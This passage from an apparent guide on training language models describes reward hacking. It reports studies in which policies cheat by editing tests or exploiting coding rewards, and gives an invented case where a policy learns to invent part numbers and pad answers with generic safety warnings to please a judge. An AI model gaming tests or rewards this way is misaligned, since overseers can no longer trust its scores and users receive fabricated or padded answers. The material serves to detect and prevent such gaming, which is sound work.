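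Khalifa and colleagues had the clearest success, on their arithmetic game with an editable test. They added an instruction about the loophole during reinforcement learning, and two models cheated almost every time. When they removed the instruction, cheating almost disappeared.

Other results are less consistent. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen 2 7B on programming answers that all contained a hack. Only two of four permitting prompts left the model performing better than it had before training, although all four did when half of the training answers were honest. In the December 2025 comparison on LeetCode problems, permitting prompts gave incomplete protection during reinforcement learning. Some policies rarely hacked once the prompt was removed, while others hacked almost as much as before. The prompt that protected best also harmed coding ability the most.

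These studies differ in exact wording, loophole and training method, so the cause of their disagreement is unclear. A policy that cheats in nearly every answer also gets little practice at the task, so inoculation is a poor choice for a run meant to improve a rare skill. A developer who tries it should run several seeds and test each trained policy without the prompt.

### A checklist for a run with mostly bad answers

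In this invented example, a company wants to train a policy to write repair instructions for unusual industrial machines. It has 400 prompts and a judge that scores answers from 0 to 10.

1. Sample and label before training. The team draws eight answers per prompt, and engineers check all 3,200. For 380 prompts (95%), no answer is usable. Good answers to some of these may just be rare, so the team draws 56 more answers for each of 20 such prompts and finds a usable one for two of them.

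2. Test the judge separately on the two groups of prompts. The within-prompt correlation between the judge's marks and the engineers' is 0.50 on the 20 prompts with a usable answer and 0.05 on the rest. The judge's preferences are almost worthless on 95% of the prompts.

3. List the features that raise the score and count them. The team compares answers to the same prompt, then adds or removes one feature at a time to check its effect. Multiplying a feature's frequency by its effect gives a rough ranking of how early it will spread.

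| Feature | Share of answers | Effect on score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary table | 20% | +0.1 | 0.020 |
| Confident closing line | 4% | +0.3 | 0.012 |
| Invented part number | 0.1% | +1.0 | 0.001 |

   Tables should spread first. Invented part numbers are last in the ranking but would do the most harm, so the team tracks them too.

4. Change the mix of prompts. If the team trained on all 400, the division by the standard deviation would give the poor groups about 95% of the weight. It removes the 380 prompts and writes 380 easier ones, for which about half of the answers are usable. It mixes the 20 harder prompts evenly through the run and keeps 50 of the removed prompts for monitoring.

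5. Repair the reward. The team treats marks within 0.5 of each other as equal, which cancels the advantage of a table, a confident closing line or both together. An invented part number is worth a full point, so this margin does not cancel it. A program therefore checks every part number against the manufacturer's catalogue and gives the answer a zero if one does not exist.

6. Run pilots with different random seeds. In three pilots, the team compares late answers with early ones and finds a shortcut that was not on its list: long strings of generic safety warnings. These appear in half of the answers by steps 140, 180 and 230. The team adds a limit on repeated warnings to the rubric and plans to end the main run at step 100, well before the earliest of these onsets. With only one set of settings to test, building a simulator would not be worth the cost.

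7. Monitor the main run with something other than the training judge. Every 20 steps, a program counts the known features in all the training answers. A stronger judge grades answers to separate test prompts and to the 50 removed ones, and engineers check a sample of its marks. The team also shows the policy some overrated answers and asks why the judge liked them.

8. Write the stopping rule before training starts. The team will stop if the training judge's average rises at two consecutive checks while the stronger judge's falls, or if any harmful feature appears in more than 10% of answers. The marks develop as follows:

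| Step | Training judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.1 | 4.0 |
| 40 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| 60 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| 80 | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 6.5 | 4.3 |

The rule takes effect at step 100, and the team goes back to the checkpoint from step 60. Engineers confirm that it answers better than the starting model and that no harmful feature has become more common. If one had, the team would go back to an earlier checkpoint before repairing the judge and resuming training. Until the policy can produce usable instructions for the 380 removed prompts, the product tells users with those machines that it has no reliable answer.
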